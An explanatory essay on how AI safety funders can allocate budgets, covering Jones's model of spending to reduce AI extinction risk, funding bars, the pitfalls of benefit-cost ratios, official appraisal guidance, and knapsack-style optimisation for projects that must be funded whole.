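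Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, asked how much of its income the United States should spend on AI risk in particular. Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person gives up consumption until the last dollar would have brought as much satisfaction as the extra chance of survival that it buys. This leads to a formula for the share of income *s* that goes to safety:

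s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the average American's $56,000 a year. The product of these three numbers is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

A fuller version drops the fixed effectiveness figure and assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In its baseline case, the danger arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a single year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. If it is 0.1%, the best plan is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar does too little good.

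Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These percentages depend on Jones's assumptions about the inputs, such as that every initial risk between 0% and 2% is equally likely. None of the runs gives weight to future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones favoured spending at least 1% of current GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

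A reader challenged the figure of $10 million per life in the comments on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about the paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). The reader objected that GiveWell's recommended charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times more cheaply, so the same money would save far more lives, with near certainty, if it went to global health. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but said Jones was trying to persuade policymakers and had therefore used the standard government method, which counts only American lives.

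Both are right about the bar, since a donor who can spend money anywhere shouldn't use $10 million per life. But AI safety can still be a good buy at $5,000 per life. One basis point of extinction risk is 0.01% of about 8 billion people, or 800,000 lives in expectation, which would cost $4 billion to save at $5,000 each. Reducing extinction risk beats the health charities, even with no weight on future people, whenever a basis point costs less than $4 billion. Linch's range and Sempere's research benchmark are well below that, but they are guesses, so the case for AI safety depends on whether a basis point really costs that little. The health charities would also run out of $5,000 opportunities long before they had spent $310 billion a year.

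### When money is plentiful

The bar falls as budgets grow. In March 2022, effective altruism seemed to have more money than good projects, with around $46 billion committed by one estimate. Wildeford's *In current EA, scalability matters* (2022) argued that funders in this position should stop trying to maximise the ratio and treat it as a bar to pass, then look for projects above the bar that can absorb a lot of money.

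In Wildeford's example, a funder can buy each of three projects only once. The fallback, GiveDeltaly, can take any amount of money and produces one unit of impact per $2,000, so the bar is 0.0005 units per dollar.

| Project | Cost | Units of impact | Cost per unit | Net benefit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 | 950 |
| Beta | $100 million | 200,000 | $500 | 150,000 |
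| Gamma | $1 billion | 300,000 | $3,333 | −200,000 |
| GiveDeltaly | any sum | 1 per $2,000 | $2,000 | 0 |

Gamma produces the most impact, but nobody should fund it because the same money would do more in GiveDeltaly. The funder can also spend $200,000 on research to find one more project like Alpha, Beta or Gamma. With $2 billion, the funder pays for Alpha, Beta, the research and the new project, then puts the rest into GiveDeltaly. If the research finds a second Alpha, the total is 1,151,800 units. If it finds a second Beta, the total is 1,000 + 400,000 + 899,850 = 1,300,850. Wildeford's post gives 1,350,350 for this plan, but the arithmetic error doesn't affect the conclusion. Although Beta has a worse ratio than Alpha, finding a second Beta adds 149,050 more units than finding a second Alpha, which is the difference between their net benefits.

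One commenter disagreed that scalability had become more important. More money had lowered the bar, which made some large projects worth funding for the first time, but the value of a new opportunity had always been

(its ratio − the bar) × the money it can absorb.

This is net benefit, since (ratio − bar) × cost equals benefit − bar × cost. For Beta it gives (0.002 − 0.0005) × $100 million = 150,000 units, as in the table. Another commenter suggested drawing each project as a rectangle, with its cost as the width and its ratio as the height, and adding a horizontal line at the bar. The area of the rectangle is the project's benefit, and the area above the line is its net benefit. A tall, narrow rectangle can have less area above the line than a low, wide one. Lowering the line adds the most area above it for the widest rectangle.

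The formula also applies to the years when effective altruists had little money and looked for projects like Alpha. Suppose the budget is only $1 million and the funder can fund part of Beta. Money left over after Alpha goes to Beta, so the bar is Beta's ratio of 0.002. A second Beta would add nothing, because the first still has room for $99 million. A second Alpha would add (0.01 − 0.002) × $100,000 = 800 units, or 400 after paying for the research. The formula holds as long as the opportunity is too small to change the bar.

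The same commenter questioned whether the funder has to choose between looking for an Alpha and a Beta. Research costs $200,000, which would produce 100 units if given to GiveDeltaly, while a second Alpha is worth 950 units. A funder with $2 billion should therefore pay for research twice and buy both, which yields 1,301,700 units in total. The funder has to choose only if it has too few researchers or too little time. If it can't find enough good projects this year, it can also invest the remaining money and wait instead of giving it to GiveDeltaly. The bar should then reflect the best use of the money at any date, allowing for investment returns and the risk that the funder's successors will spend it badly.

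## How side effects and harms change a ratio

When a project has harmful side effects, its ratio depends on whether the funder records them as costs or as lost benefits, but its net benefit is the same either way. Ranking by ratio is still tempting because it needs no funding bar, and estimates of the bar differ widely.

Suppose a mentoring programme costs $10M. Its trainees go on to do work worth 10 points, but the senior researchers who teach them give up research worth 4. The funder can record the lost research in two ways:

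- **As a lost benefit.** The programme yields 10 − 4 = 6 points for $10M, so its ratio is 0.6.
- **As a cost.** At a bar of 0.4 points per $1M, replacing the lost research would take 4 ÷ 0.4 = $10M. The programme then yields 10 points for $20M, so its ratio is 0.5.

A rival project that yields 5.5 points for $10M, with no side effects, has a ratio of 0.55. It ranks below the mentoring programme if the funder subtracts the lost research from the benefit, and above it if the funder adds the research to the cost. The programme's net benefit is 2 points either way (6 − 0.4 × 10 or 10 − 0.4 × 20), and the rival's is 1.5.

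Consider a project with benefit b, harm h and cost c, where the bar is λ units of benefit per unit of cost. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives a ratio of (b − h) ÷ c, while adding it to the cost gives b ÷ (c + h/λ). The net benefit is b − h − λc either way.

Recording a harm of h points as a cost, instead of subtracting it from the benefit, always moves the ratio towards the bar, λ. The top of the fraction is h points higher and the bottom is h/λ dollars higher, and h divided by h/λ is λ. A project above the bar therefore stays above it, and a project below stays below. Its place in the list can still change, so a funder who works down the list until the money runs out may fund different projects.

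### Averted costs

The same thing happens when a project saves money. Suppose the evaluations group, which costs $40M and yields 32 points, builds testing tools that save the funder's other grantees $10M. If the funder subtracts the saving from the cost, the group's ratio is 32 ÷ 30 = 1.07, above the fellowship's 1.0. If the funder instead counts the 4 points that $10M would buy elsewhere as a benefit, the ratio is 36 ÷ 40 = 0.9, below the fellowship's. The net benefit is 20 points in both cases.

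Stephen Birch and Cam Donaldson examined this problem in two 1987 papers. In *Cost-benefit analysis*, they complained that the literature was full of studies that added averted costs to a project's benefits, or treated reduced benefits as an extra "psychic" cost. They showed that such mistakes can make a relatively inefficient project look efficient, and the reverse. In *Applications of cost-benefit analysis to health care*, they illustrated the problem with published appraisals of medical techniques, and blamed analysts who used "cost" and "benefit" interchangeably for a programme's good and bad features.

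They regarded these as errors, so they evidently thought each effect had a correct place. But they didn't recommend net benefit instead, because they thought it also failed when projects were indivisible and the budget was fixed.

### Negative costs and benefits

Some projects save more money than they cost, and some do more harm than good. Their ratios can be negative, and negative ratios are useless for ranking.

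Suppose merging two teams of evaluators saves $10M and adds 5 points because their results become comparable. The merger's ratio is 5 ÷ −10 = −0.5. A $10M publicity campaign that backfires and does 5 points of harm has the same ratio, −5 ÷ 10 = −0.5. If $10M is worth 4 points, the merger's net benefit is 5 + 4 = 9 points and the campaign's is −5 − 4 = −9.

The size of a negative ratio doesn't help with ranking either. If the merger saved $20M instead of $10M, its ratio would be −0.25. If it brought 10 points instead of 5, its ratio would be −1. Both changes are improvements, but they move the ratio in opposite directions.

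Health economists picture costs and effects on a plane, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. It has four quadrants:

- **Top right: costs money and does good.** Most projects are here. They are worth funding if their ratio is above the bar.
- **Bottom right: saves money and does good.** These projects are always worth doing.
- **Top left: costs money and does harm.** These projects are never worth doing.
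- **Bottom left: saves money and does harm.** Closing a programme is the usual example. It is worth doing if the ratio is below the bar, because the money then does more good elsewhere.

Closing a $10M programme that yields 2 points has a ratio of −2 ÷ −10 = 0.2. If the $10M saved is worth 4 points, the net benefit is −2 + 4 = 2 points. Closing a $10M programme that yields 8 points is a worse decision, with a net benefit of −8 + 4 = −4 points, but it has a higher ratio of 0.8.

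The bar is a sloping line through the centre of the plane, and every project below it has a positive net benefit. A ratio gives only the slope of the line from the centre to a project. Projects in the opposite quadrant can have the same ratio, but with the signs of both effect and cost reversed.

Negative costs can arise from ordinary accounting. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), which the US government has since revoked, told agencies what to do when they could not value a rule's main benefit in money. They had to subtract from the cost any side benefits they could value, and the circular noted that the result might be below zero. They also had to discard any option that another one "strongly dominates" by being both more effective and cheaper, a comparison that needs no ratio.

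### Safety work that may speed up AI

AI safety funders sometimes disagree about whether a grant does any good. For example, research on getting models to follow instructions can also make them more useful and profitable, which may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Suppose a $20M grant for such research brings 20 points of safety but does 24 points of harm by speeding up AI. If the funder subtracts the harm from the benefit, the ratio is −4 ÷ 20 = −0.2. If the funder prices the harm at the bar and adds it to the cost, the cost is 20 + 60 = $80M and the ratio is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The grant would do more harm than good even if it were free, but the second ratio makes it look like a weak but useful project, perhaps one to fund in a richer year. Its net benefit is −12 points by either method.

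In practice, the funder wouldn't know the size of the harm. If it is equally likely to be 4 points or 24, the grant leads to either a gain of 16 points or a loss of 4. The average is a gain of 6 points, which gives a ratio of 0.3 and a net benefit of −2.

Anthropic's founding led to a dispute of this kind. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund AI safety work. Critics argue that they helped another company join the AI race, and that investing in Anthropic made it harder for them to criticise it later. Tallinn replies that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, though having sympathetic investors may have helped with early recruiting. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, so that more money is available if AI advances quickly, when safety work is most needed. He also makes grants through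 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where doubts about whether a grant helps or harms come up regularly.

A profitable investment has a negative cost, so its ratio is easy to misread. Suppose a funder puts $50M into an AI company, gets back $250M in today's money, and gives the $200M profit to open-ended grants, which yield 80 points, or 0.4 per $1M. If the investment itself does 20 points of harm, its ratio is −20 ÷ −200 = 0.1 and its net benefit is 80 − 20 = 60 points. If it does 100 points of harm, its ratio is 0.5, which seems to clear the 0.4 bar, but its net benefit is −20. Tallinn's argument that others would have supplied the money implies that the harm was small. The critics think it was larger, and nobody has measured it.

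### Official guidance

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs agencies on the economic analysis of federal programmes in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). The standard test is net present value, which OMB justifies on the grounds that programmes with a positive net present value increase society's resources. Agencies can also report measures such as injuries prevented per dollar, but only as supplementary information. They can compare cost-effectiveness when putting a dollar value on the benefits is unnecessary or impractical.

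When a subsidy replaces something that would have happened anyway, the OMB circular lets analysts either list the displaced activity as a cost or count only the additional gain as a benefit. The research that the mentoring programme displaces could therefore be recorded either way. Both methods give the same net present value, but the ratios would differ. The circular also requires costs to reflect what the resources would earn in their most productive use elsewhere, which is the idea behind the funding bar.

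OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023) replaced the 1992 circular and went further, saying that agencies should generally prefer the projects with the highest net benefits. Less than 18 months later, Vought (2025) revoked it in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* and restored the 1992 version. OMB (2026) still treats Circular A-94 as current in this year's discount rates.

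Circular A-4, the companion guidance on regulations, has a similar history. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* (2025) reports that OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. The 2003 circular states more directly that the ratio of benefits to costs is not a meaningful indicator of net benefits and can mislead when used alone. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, some experts doubt that the government followed the proper procedure for the change. They say that the law requires peer review of such guidance and that none had begun nearly ten months after the president ordered the switch.

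British departments have to follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the current edition of the government's guide to appraising public spending. It uses three main measures:

- Net present social value is all benefits minus all costs, to anyone in the UK.
- The benefit-cost ratio divides all benefits by all costs.
- Return on public sector cost subtracts the costs that fall outside the public sector from the benefits, then divides by the cost to the public sector.

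HM Treasury warns that the benefit-cost ratio depends on whether analysts treat carbon emissions as a cost or as a reduction in benefits, while net present social value and the return on public sector cost do not. Suppose a road brings benefits of £300M, costs the government £100M and causes emissions that do £50M of harm. The benefit-cost ratio is 300 ÷ 150 = 2 if emissions are a cost, and 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5 if they are a reduction in benefits. The net present social value is £150M and the return on public sector cost is 2.5 either way.

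Payments such as taxes and grants can cause a similar distortion. They are a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so an analyst who includes them adds the same sum to the numerator and denominator, which moves the ratio towards one.

These technical points were not the main reason the government changed its guidance. Regional leaders had argued for years that the Green Book held back public investment outside London and the south-east of England. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) reports that the 2025 review found a continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios. The new edition tells officials not to reject a proposal because its ratio falls below a threshold such as two. Even a proposal with a ratio below one can be good value if it has large benefits that analysts can't express in money, although it should face rigorous scrutiny.

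This objection applies equally to net present social value, which leaves out the same benefits. HM Treasury says that no single measure is enough to make a decision, and that officials should use these measures only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. Projects that all aim to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe arguably meet that condition, but only if the funder can estimate their benefits in a common unit.

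### The case for ratios

Ratios have an important advantage when people disagree about what a benefit is worth. A funder can rank the fellowship above the evaluations group by ratio without deciding whether reducing risk by a basis point is worth $5 million or $20 billion.

A fixed definition of cost also removes most of the ambiguity. HM Treasury's return on public sector cost puts only the scarce budget on the bottom of the fraction and everything else on top. An AI safety funder can do the same by counting only its own money as a cost and subtracting any harm from the benefit. The mentoring programme then has a ratio of 0.6, calculated without a bar. Converting the lost research into money and adding it to the cost requires a bar, which loses the main advantage of using a ratio.

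The rule also determines how to record the $10M saved by the evaluations group's tools. If the grantees return the money to the funder, the cost falls by $10M and the ratio is 1.07. If they keep it and spend it on other safety work at 0.4 points per $1M, the benefit rises by 4 points and the ratio is 0.9.

When someone else pays part of an intervention's cost, the funder has to find out what they would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a government pays $60M of the alignment institute's $160M. The funder's cost falls to $100M and the ratio rises to 1.04, the best on the list, provided that the government wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on AI safety. If it would have spent the money on safety work that yields 0.4 points per $1M, the institute displaces 24 points and the ratio is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8.

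Even with a fixed convention, a ratio can't rank a project that returns more money than it costs. The funder has to judge profitable investments and money-saving mergers by their net benefit, which requires a bar for benefit per dollar.

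## Projects that must be funded whole

If projects could be funded in part, a funder with $200M would pay for the fellowship, the evaluations group, the policy group and three quarters of the alignment institute, and would get 141 points. But an institute with three quarters of its money may have a half-equipped building and too few researchers to do its work. If each project yields its benefit only when fully funded, the funder has to choose a set of whole projects, and neither rule reliably finds the best set.

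This is the 0-1 knapsack problem. With benefits bᵢ, costs cᵢ and a budget of B as before, the task is to

maximise Σ xᵢbᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Only the last condition is new. *0-1 Knapsack problem*, a textbook chapter, calls this the simplest problem in integer programming and notes that it is also part of many harder ones.

In the AI safety example, the open-ended grants are still divisible and take any leftover money at 0.4 points per $1M. A funder who follows the ratio rule first funds the three small projects, which cost $80M and yield 63 points. The institute ranks next, but it costs $160M and only $120M remains. That money goes to grants and adds 120 × 0.4 = 48 points, for a total of 111. Funding the institute and the evaluations group instead uses the full $200M and yields 104 + 32 = 136 points, the most any combination can achieve. The institute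 with the fellowship and the policy group also costs $200M and yields 135.

Each small project yields more benefit per dollar than the institute. But funding all three leaves too little money for the institute, so $120M yields 0.4 points per $1M instead of 0.65. No project's ratio includes this loss, because the loss depends on the size of the budget and the other projects in the list.

### Why a bar can't fix the problem

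A bar of 0.65 leads the funder to the best plan when projects are divisible, but no bar does when they must be funded whole. The best set includes the institute, which passes only if the bar is 0.65 or lower. The fellowship (1.0), the policy group (0.7) and the evaluations group also pass any such bar, and the four projects together cost $240M, which is over budget. The best set leaves out two projects that are better per dollar than the institute, and no cutoff on a list of ratios can produce that result.

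Ranking by net benefit at a bar of 0.4 happens to work here because the first two projects on that list use up the budget exactly. Now suppose that the budget is $160M and the institute yields 90 points instead of 104. Its net benefit is 90 − 64 = 26 points, still the highest on the list, so the funder spends the whole budget on it and gets 90 points. The ratio rule gives the right answer this time, because it funds the three small projects, which yield 63 points, and leaves $80M for grants that yield another 32, for a total of 95.

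The 32 points from the leftover money determine which option is better. In *Cost-benefit analysis*, Birch and Donaldson argued that a project that looks the most efficient on its own can be relatively inefficient once the funder considers what remains in the budget. They recommended identifying and valuing the uses of that remainder.

Ranking by net benefit can also fail much more badly. MIT's lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms I* (2009) include an example that amounts to this. One project costs $100M and yields 100 points, while a hundred others cost $1M each and yield 99 points each. Leftover money has no other use, so the bar is zero and net benefit equals benefit. A funder with $100M who starts with the largest net benefit gets 100 points, when the hundred smaller projects would have yielded 9,900.

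### Packing net benefit into the budget

Net benefit is still the right quantity to add up, even though it is the wrong one to rank by. If leftover money earns λ points per $1M, the funder's total is the benefit of the chosen projects plus the return on what they leave:

total = Σ xᵢbᵢ + λ(B − Σ xᵢcᵢ) = λB + Σ xᵢ(bᵢ − λcᵢ).

The total equals the bar times the budget, plus the sum of the funded projects' net benefits. The same expression appears in the Lagrangian for divisible projects, where λ is an imaginary price on unspent money. Here it gives the actual total because the open-ended grants yield 0.4 points per $1M. With $200M, the bar times the budget is 80 points whatever the funder chooses. Funding the institute and the evaluations group adds 40 + 16, for a total of 136. Funding the three small projects instead adds 6 + 16 + 9, for a total of 111.

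So the funder has to find the set of projects that fits the budget and has the largest total net benefit. If the budget covers every project with a positive net benefit, the funder should pay for them all, and it doesn't matter that they are indivisible. In the example, this happens with a budget of $240M or more. Below that, the funder faces a knapsack problem in which each project's value is its net benefit and its weight is its cost.

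Both rules are shortcuts for solving this knapsack problem. The net-benefit rule funds the project with the largest net benefit first, regardless of its cost. Ranking projects by net benefit per unit of cost instead gives the same order as the ratio rule. Net benefit is cost × (ratio − λ), so net benefit per unit of cost is the ratio minus λ, and subtracting the same λ from every ratio doesn't change their order.

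The exact answer comes from dynamic programming, a method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It solves a large problem by first solving small versions of it and keeping the answers. Here the small versions have smaller budgets and fewer projects. The funder considers the projects one at a time and records, for every budget in steps of $10M, the largest net benefit obtainable so far. When a new project comes up, there are only two possibilities for each budget:

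- Leave the project out. The best result is the one already recorded for that budget.
- Include it. The best result is its net benefit plus the one already recorded for the money it leaves.

The funder records the larger of the two. The table shows the results in points at a bar of 0.4. Each column adds one project to those before it.

| Budget ($M) | Fellowship | + Evaluations group | + Policy group | + Alignment institute |
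|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 50–60 | 6 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 70 | 6 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 80–150 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 31 |
| 160 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 170–180 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 46 |
| 190 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 49 |
| 200 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 56 |

At $70M, the best result without the policy group is 22. Funding the group adds 9 points of net benefit and leaves $40M, for which the previous column gives 16, so the entry for the policy group is 25. In the bottom right corner, leaving out the institute gives 31, while including it gives 40 plus the 16 recorded for the remaining $40M, or 56. Adding the 80 points for the budget gives 136.

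The funder works backwards to find which projects produced the 56. Adding the institute raised the entry for $200M, so the institute is in the set, and $40M remains. Adding the policy group did not change the entry for $40M, so the policy group is not in the set. Adding the evaluations group raised that entry from 6 to 16, so the evaluations group is in the set, and no money remains for the fellowship.

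The same table gives the best plan for every smaller budget, and one more step of the calculation extends it to $210M.

| Budget ($M) | Best plan | Total (points) | Gain from the last $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Three small projects, $70M of grants | 91 | 4 |
| 160 | Institute | 104 | 13 |
| 170 | Institute, fellowship | 114 | 10 |
| 180 | Institute, fellowship, $10M of grants | 118 | 4 |
| 190 | Institute, policy group | 125 | 7 |
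| 200 | Institute, evaluations group | 136 | 11 |
| 210 | Institute, evaluations group, fellowship | 146 | 10 |

Because these projects must be funded whole, the return on extra money rises and falls as the budget grows, whereas with divisible projects it could only fall. Raising the budget from $150M to $160M adds 1.3 points per extra $1M, more than the ratio of any project on the list, because the funder can then fund the institute in place of a large sum in grants. The fellowship has the best ratio, yet it loses its funding at $160M, regains it at $170M, loses it again at $190M and regains it at $210M.

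The bar for a new project therefore depends on its size. If the funder with $200M pays for a new $10M project, the budget for everything else falls to $190M and the points from everything else fall from 136 to 125, so the new project has to yield more than 11 points, or 1.1 per $1M. A new $30M project reduces the points from everything else to 114, so it has to yield more than 22 points, but that is only 0.73 per $1M. Paulden and McCabe (2017), in *The Impact of Non-Divisibility, Diminishing Marginal Returns to Scale*, found this pattern when they simulated a health system that spends its budget, considers a new technology and then rearranges its spending. When technologies were indivisible, the cost-effectiveness threshold moved in steps and depended on how much the new technology cost and whether it used or released money.

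### How much the ratio rule can lose

A funder may still prefer the ratio rule because it is quick and easy to explain. Several theorems limit how much this can cost.

**Dantzig's bound** is the best total a funder could reach if projects were divisible, including the affordable fraction of the first project that doesn't fit. No set of whole projects can exceed it on the same budget. In the example the bound is 141 points, so a funder who has found the 136-point plan knows that no other plan can improve on it by more than 5 points.

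The bound can approach twice the true optimum. Suppose two projects each cost $100M and yield 100 points, and the budget is $199M. The bound is 199 points, but the funder can afford only one project and gets 100.

Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter limit. In the example, the best total without the institute is 111. With the institute, the plan has 104 points and $40M left, which would buy at most the fellowship and three quarters of the evaluations group, or 10 + 24 = 34 points. The limit is now 138. Adding the whole evaluations group to the institute uses up the money and gives a total of 136. Without the evaluations group, the fellowship and the policy group use exactly $40M and the total is 135. These cases cover every possibility, so 136 is the optimum. This method is called branch and bound, and *0-1 Knapsack problem* dates its first use on this problem to 1967. It often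 needs to examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations, because it can drop any case whose limit is below the total of a plan already found.

Without a fallback, the ratio rule can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. *CS 598CSC* (Chekuri and Fox, 2009), a set of course notes on approximation algorithms, gives an example with two projects. One costs $1M and yields 2 points. The other costs the whole budget and yields 1 point per $1M. A funder with $200M who starts with the better ratio funds the first project, can no longer afford the second, and gets 2 points instead of 200. The loss grows without limit as the budget grows.

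The open-ended grants prevent a loss this large. In the same example, spending the leftover $199M on them would bring 79.6 points, for a total of 81.6. More generally, a funder with these grants as a fallback gets at least λ points per $1M, and no funder can get more points per $1M than the highest ratio on the list. The ratio rule therefore achieves at least a fraction λ ÷ (highest ratio) of the optimum, which is 40% for the four AI safety projects.

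A funder can guarantee at least half the optimal benefit by modifying the ratio rule. The funder works down the list by ratio until a project doesn't fit, then funds either the projects already selected or that one project alone, whichever yields more. Let P be the total benefit of the selected projects and b the benefit of the one that doesn't fit. Dantzig's bound is P plus a fraction of b, so the optimum is at most P + b, and the larger of P and b must be at least half the optimum.

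In the example, the institute plus $40M of grants yields 104 + 16 = 120 points, compared with 111 for the small projects and grants. The repaired rule picks the institute and gets 88% of the optimum. In general, though, it can't guarantee more than half. Suppose the budget is $200M and the options are two $100M projects worth 100 points each and a $1M project with a slightly higher ratio. The funder buys the $1M project and can then afford only one of the others, for a total of about 101 points out of a possible 200.

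Chekuri and Fox also prove a stronger result. The funder tries every combination of up to *h* projects, fills the remaining budget by ratio each time, and keeps the best plan. This gets at least 1 − 1/*h* of the optimum, so *h* = 10 guarantees 90%. A funder with only a few very large candidates can use the idea informally by deciding on those first and ranking the rest. If the funder includes the institute, $40M remains. The funder then adds the fellowship, skips the evaluations group because too little money is left, and adds the policy group. The total is 135 points, one point less than the best plan.

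**Small projects.** If no project costs more than a share *s* of the budget, the ratio rule gets at least 1 − *s* of the optimum. Suppose the funder has spent C on projects with a total benefit of P when the next one doesn't fit. That project costs at most *s*B and would have taken the total over B, so C is more than (1 − *s*)B. The next project's ratio is no higher than the average so far, P ÷ C. Dantzig's bound, which values the unspent money at the next project's ratio, is therefore at most

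P + (B − C) × P ÷ C = P × B ÷ C.

So P is at least C ÷ B of the bound, which is more than 1 − *s*.

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to spend in a year and its largest candidate project costs $160M, the size of the largest grant in Coefficient Giving's account of its work. The ratio rule then achieves at least 84% of the optimum. If the budget is only $200M, the guarantee falls to 20%, although the funder in the example gets 82%.

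For a funder with a fallback, the loss in points is also less than the net benefit of the first project that doesn't fit. Dantzig's bound values the unspent money at that project's ratio, but the funder earns λ on it, so the loss is at most (ratio − λ) × the unspent money. That is less than the project's net benefit because the unspent money is less than the project's cost.

For the institute, this limit is 40 points, and the actual loss is 25. With a budget of $1 billion, the funder would get at least 400 points from grants alone, so losing fewer than 40 means losing less than a tenth of the optimum. If the first project that doesn't fit has a small net benefit, the funder can stop there without checking the alternatives.

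### Fifty projects

A list of fifty projects has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that solved every knapsack problem quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. Here "quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits in the input.

Dynamic programming fails this definition, but the reason rarely matters to a funder. It takes about as many comparisons as the number of projects times the number of steps in the budget, and writing the budget with one more digit multiplies the steps by ten while making the input only slightly longer. With fifty projects and a $1 billion budget in steps of $1 million, it takes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 comparisons, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. In steps of one dollar, it would take 50 billion.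 NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst cases, so it gives a grant-maker with fifty candidates no reason to fall back on the ratio rule.

A funder who needs fine steps in the budget can round the benefits instead. Chekuri and Fox's method scales the benefits, rounds them down to whole numbers and solves the rounded problem exactly. For *n* projects and a maximum loss of a fraction ε of the benefit, the work is proportional to *n*³ ÷ ε. With fifty projects and a loss of at most 1%, that is 12.5 million steps. AI safety funders seldom know a benefit to within a factor of two, so a 1% loss from rounding is trivial.

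NP-hardness does rule out a quick method that is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of points of the optimum on every list, unless quick methods also exist for all those other problems. The MIT notes prove this by contradiction. Suppose a quick method always came within 5 points, and we ran it after multiplying every benefit by 6. A loss of at most 5 points would then be a loss of less than 1 point on the original scale. If the original benefits are whole numbers, that loss must be zero, so the method would have solved the problem exactly. The argument doesn't apply to percentage guarantees, because they don't change when the benefits are multiplied.

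### The dispute in health economics

Health economists argued for years about whether indivisible programmes make their usual rules worthless. Birch and Gafni (1992), in *Cost effectiveness/utility analyses*, wanted health systems to use integer programming because real programmes are indivisible. They also made three other objections to the usual rules:

- The rules don't guarantee an improvement in welfare when health has several dimensions, such as survival and the ability to live independently.
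- They ignore the health that patients lose when a health system cuts existing programmes to pay for new ones.
- Comparing the extra cost and extra benefit of rival versions of a programme can lead to inefficient choices.

Johannesson and Weinstein conceded the point about indivisibility but traced the strange results in Birch and Gafni's examples to mistakes such as failing to discard treatments that cost more and do less than an alternative.

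Birch and Gafni (1993), in *Changing the problem to fit the solution*, replied that the concession defeated the argument, because health care projects aren't completely divisible and don't have constant returns. A rule that needs both conditions therefore doesn't fit the decisions analysts face. Birch and Gafni wanted economists to treat evaluation as dividing a given budget among programmes.

Much of the disagreement was about how large programmes are compared with the budget. Johannesson and Weinstein thought decisions usually concern small changes at the margin of a budget that nobody has stated exactly. If so, *s* is small, and the theorem for small projects shows the ratio rule loses little. Birch and Gafni had in mind a decision maker with a fixed sum and programmes that take up much of it, like the funder with $200M and a $160M institute. For that decision maker, the theorem guarantees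 almost nothing.

Sendi describes another rule from Birch and Gafni, for decision makers who can't solve the whole problem. The decision maker looks for an existing programme whose cancellation would release enough money for a new one, and makes the swap if the new programme brings more health than the old one. This never makes things worse, and it needs no threshold. It doesn't always find the best plan, though, because several swaps may pass the test.

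Suppose the funder is paying for the three small projects and $120M of grants, and then considers the institute. Cancelling the grants and the evaluations group releases $160M and loses 48 + 32 = 80 points. The institute adds 104 points, so the total rises from 111 to 135. Cancelling the grants, the fellowship and the policy group instead loses 79 points and brings the total to 136. A funder who considers cancelling only one item at a time finds no swap, because even the grants release only $120M, which is too little to fund the institute.

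In 1996 Aaron Stinnett and David Paltiel offered a framework that covered both positions. As Sendi explains, they used mixed integer programming, in which some quantities can take any value and others must be whole numbers. An immunisation programme, for example, may be worthless until it reaches enough people to stop the disease spreading, and expandable after that. An analyst can write this as

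m × y ≤ x ≤ y, where y is 0 or 1,

with x the fraction of the programme that the health system buys and m the smallest fraction that works. If y is 0, x must be 0. If y is 1, x can be anything from m to 1.

In the AI safety example, the outcome depends heavily on whether the institute is completely indivisible. Suppose it could open with $100M and its benefit grew in proportion to its budget from there. Its smallest workable fraction would be 100 ÷ 160 = 0.625. The best divisible plan buys 0.75 of the institute, so the funder could carry out that plan and get all 141 points. A funder considering an expensive project should therefore ask what its smallest useful version would cost.

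Stinnett and Paltiel's framework can also handle programmes that affect one another and ethical limits on the allocation. The analyst solves the problem with and without a limit to find how much it reduces the total benefit. If the funder with $200M has promised to support the fellowship, the best remaining plan yields 135 points, 1 fewer than with no promise. Promising to support all three small projects would instead reduce the total by 25 points.

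These methods need a complete list of programmes with their costs and benefits, which few health systems have. *Incorporating affordability concerns within cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* adds that following the optimal plan would require constantly starting and stopping services, much as the fellowship gains and loses funding whenever the AI safety budget changes. It treats ratio-based decision rules as a workable approximation whose accuracy depends partly on how divisible programmes are relative to total spending.

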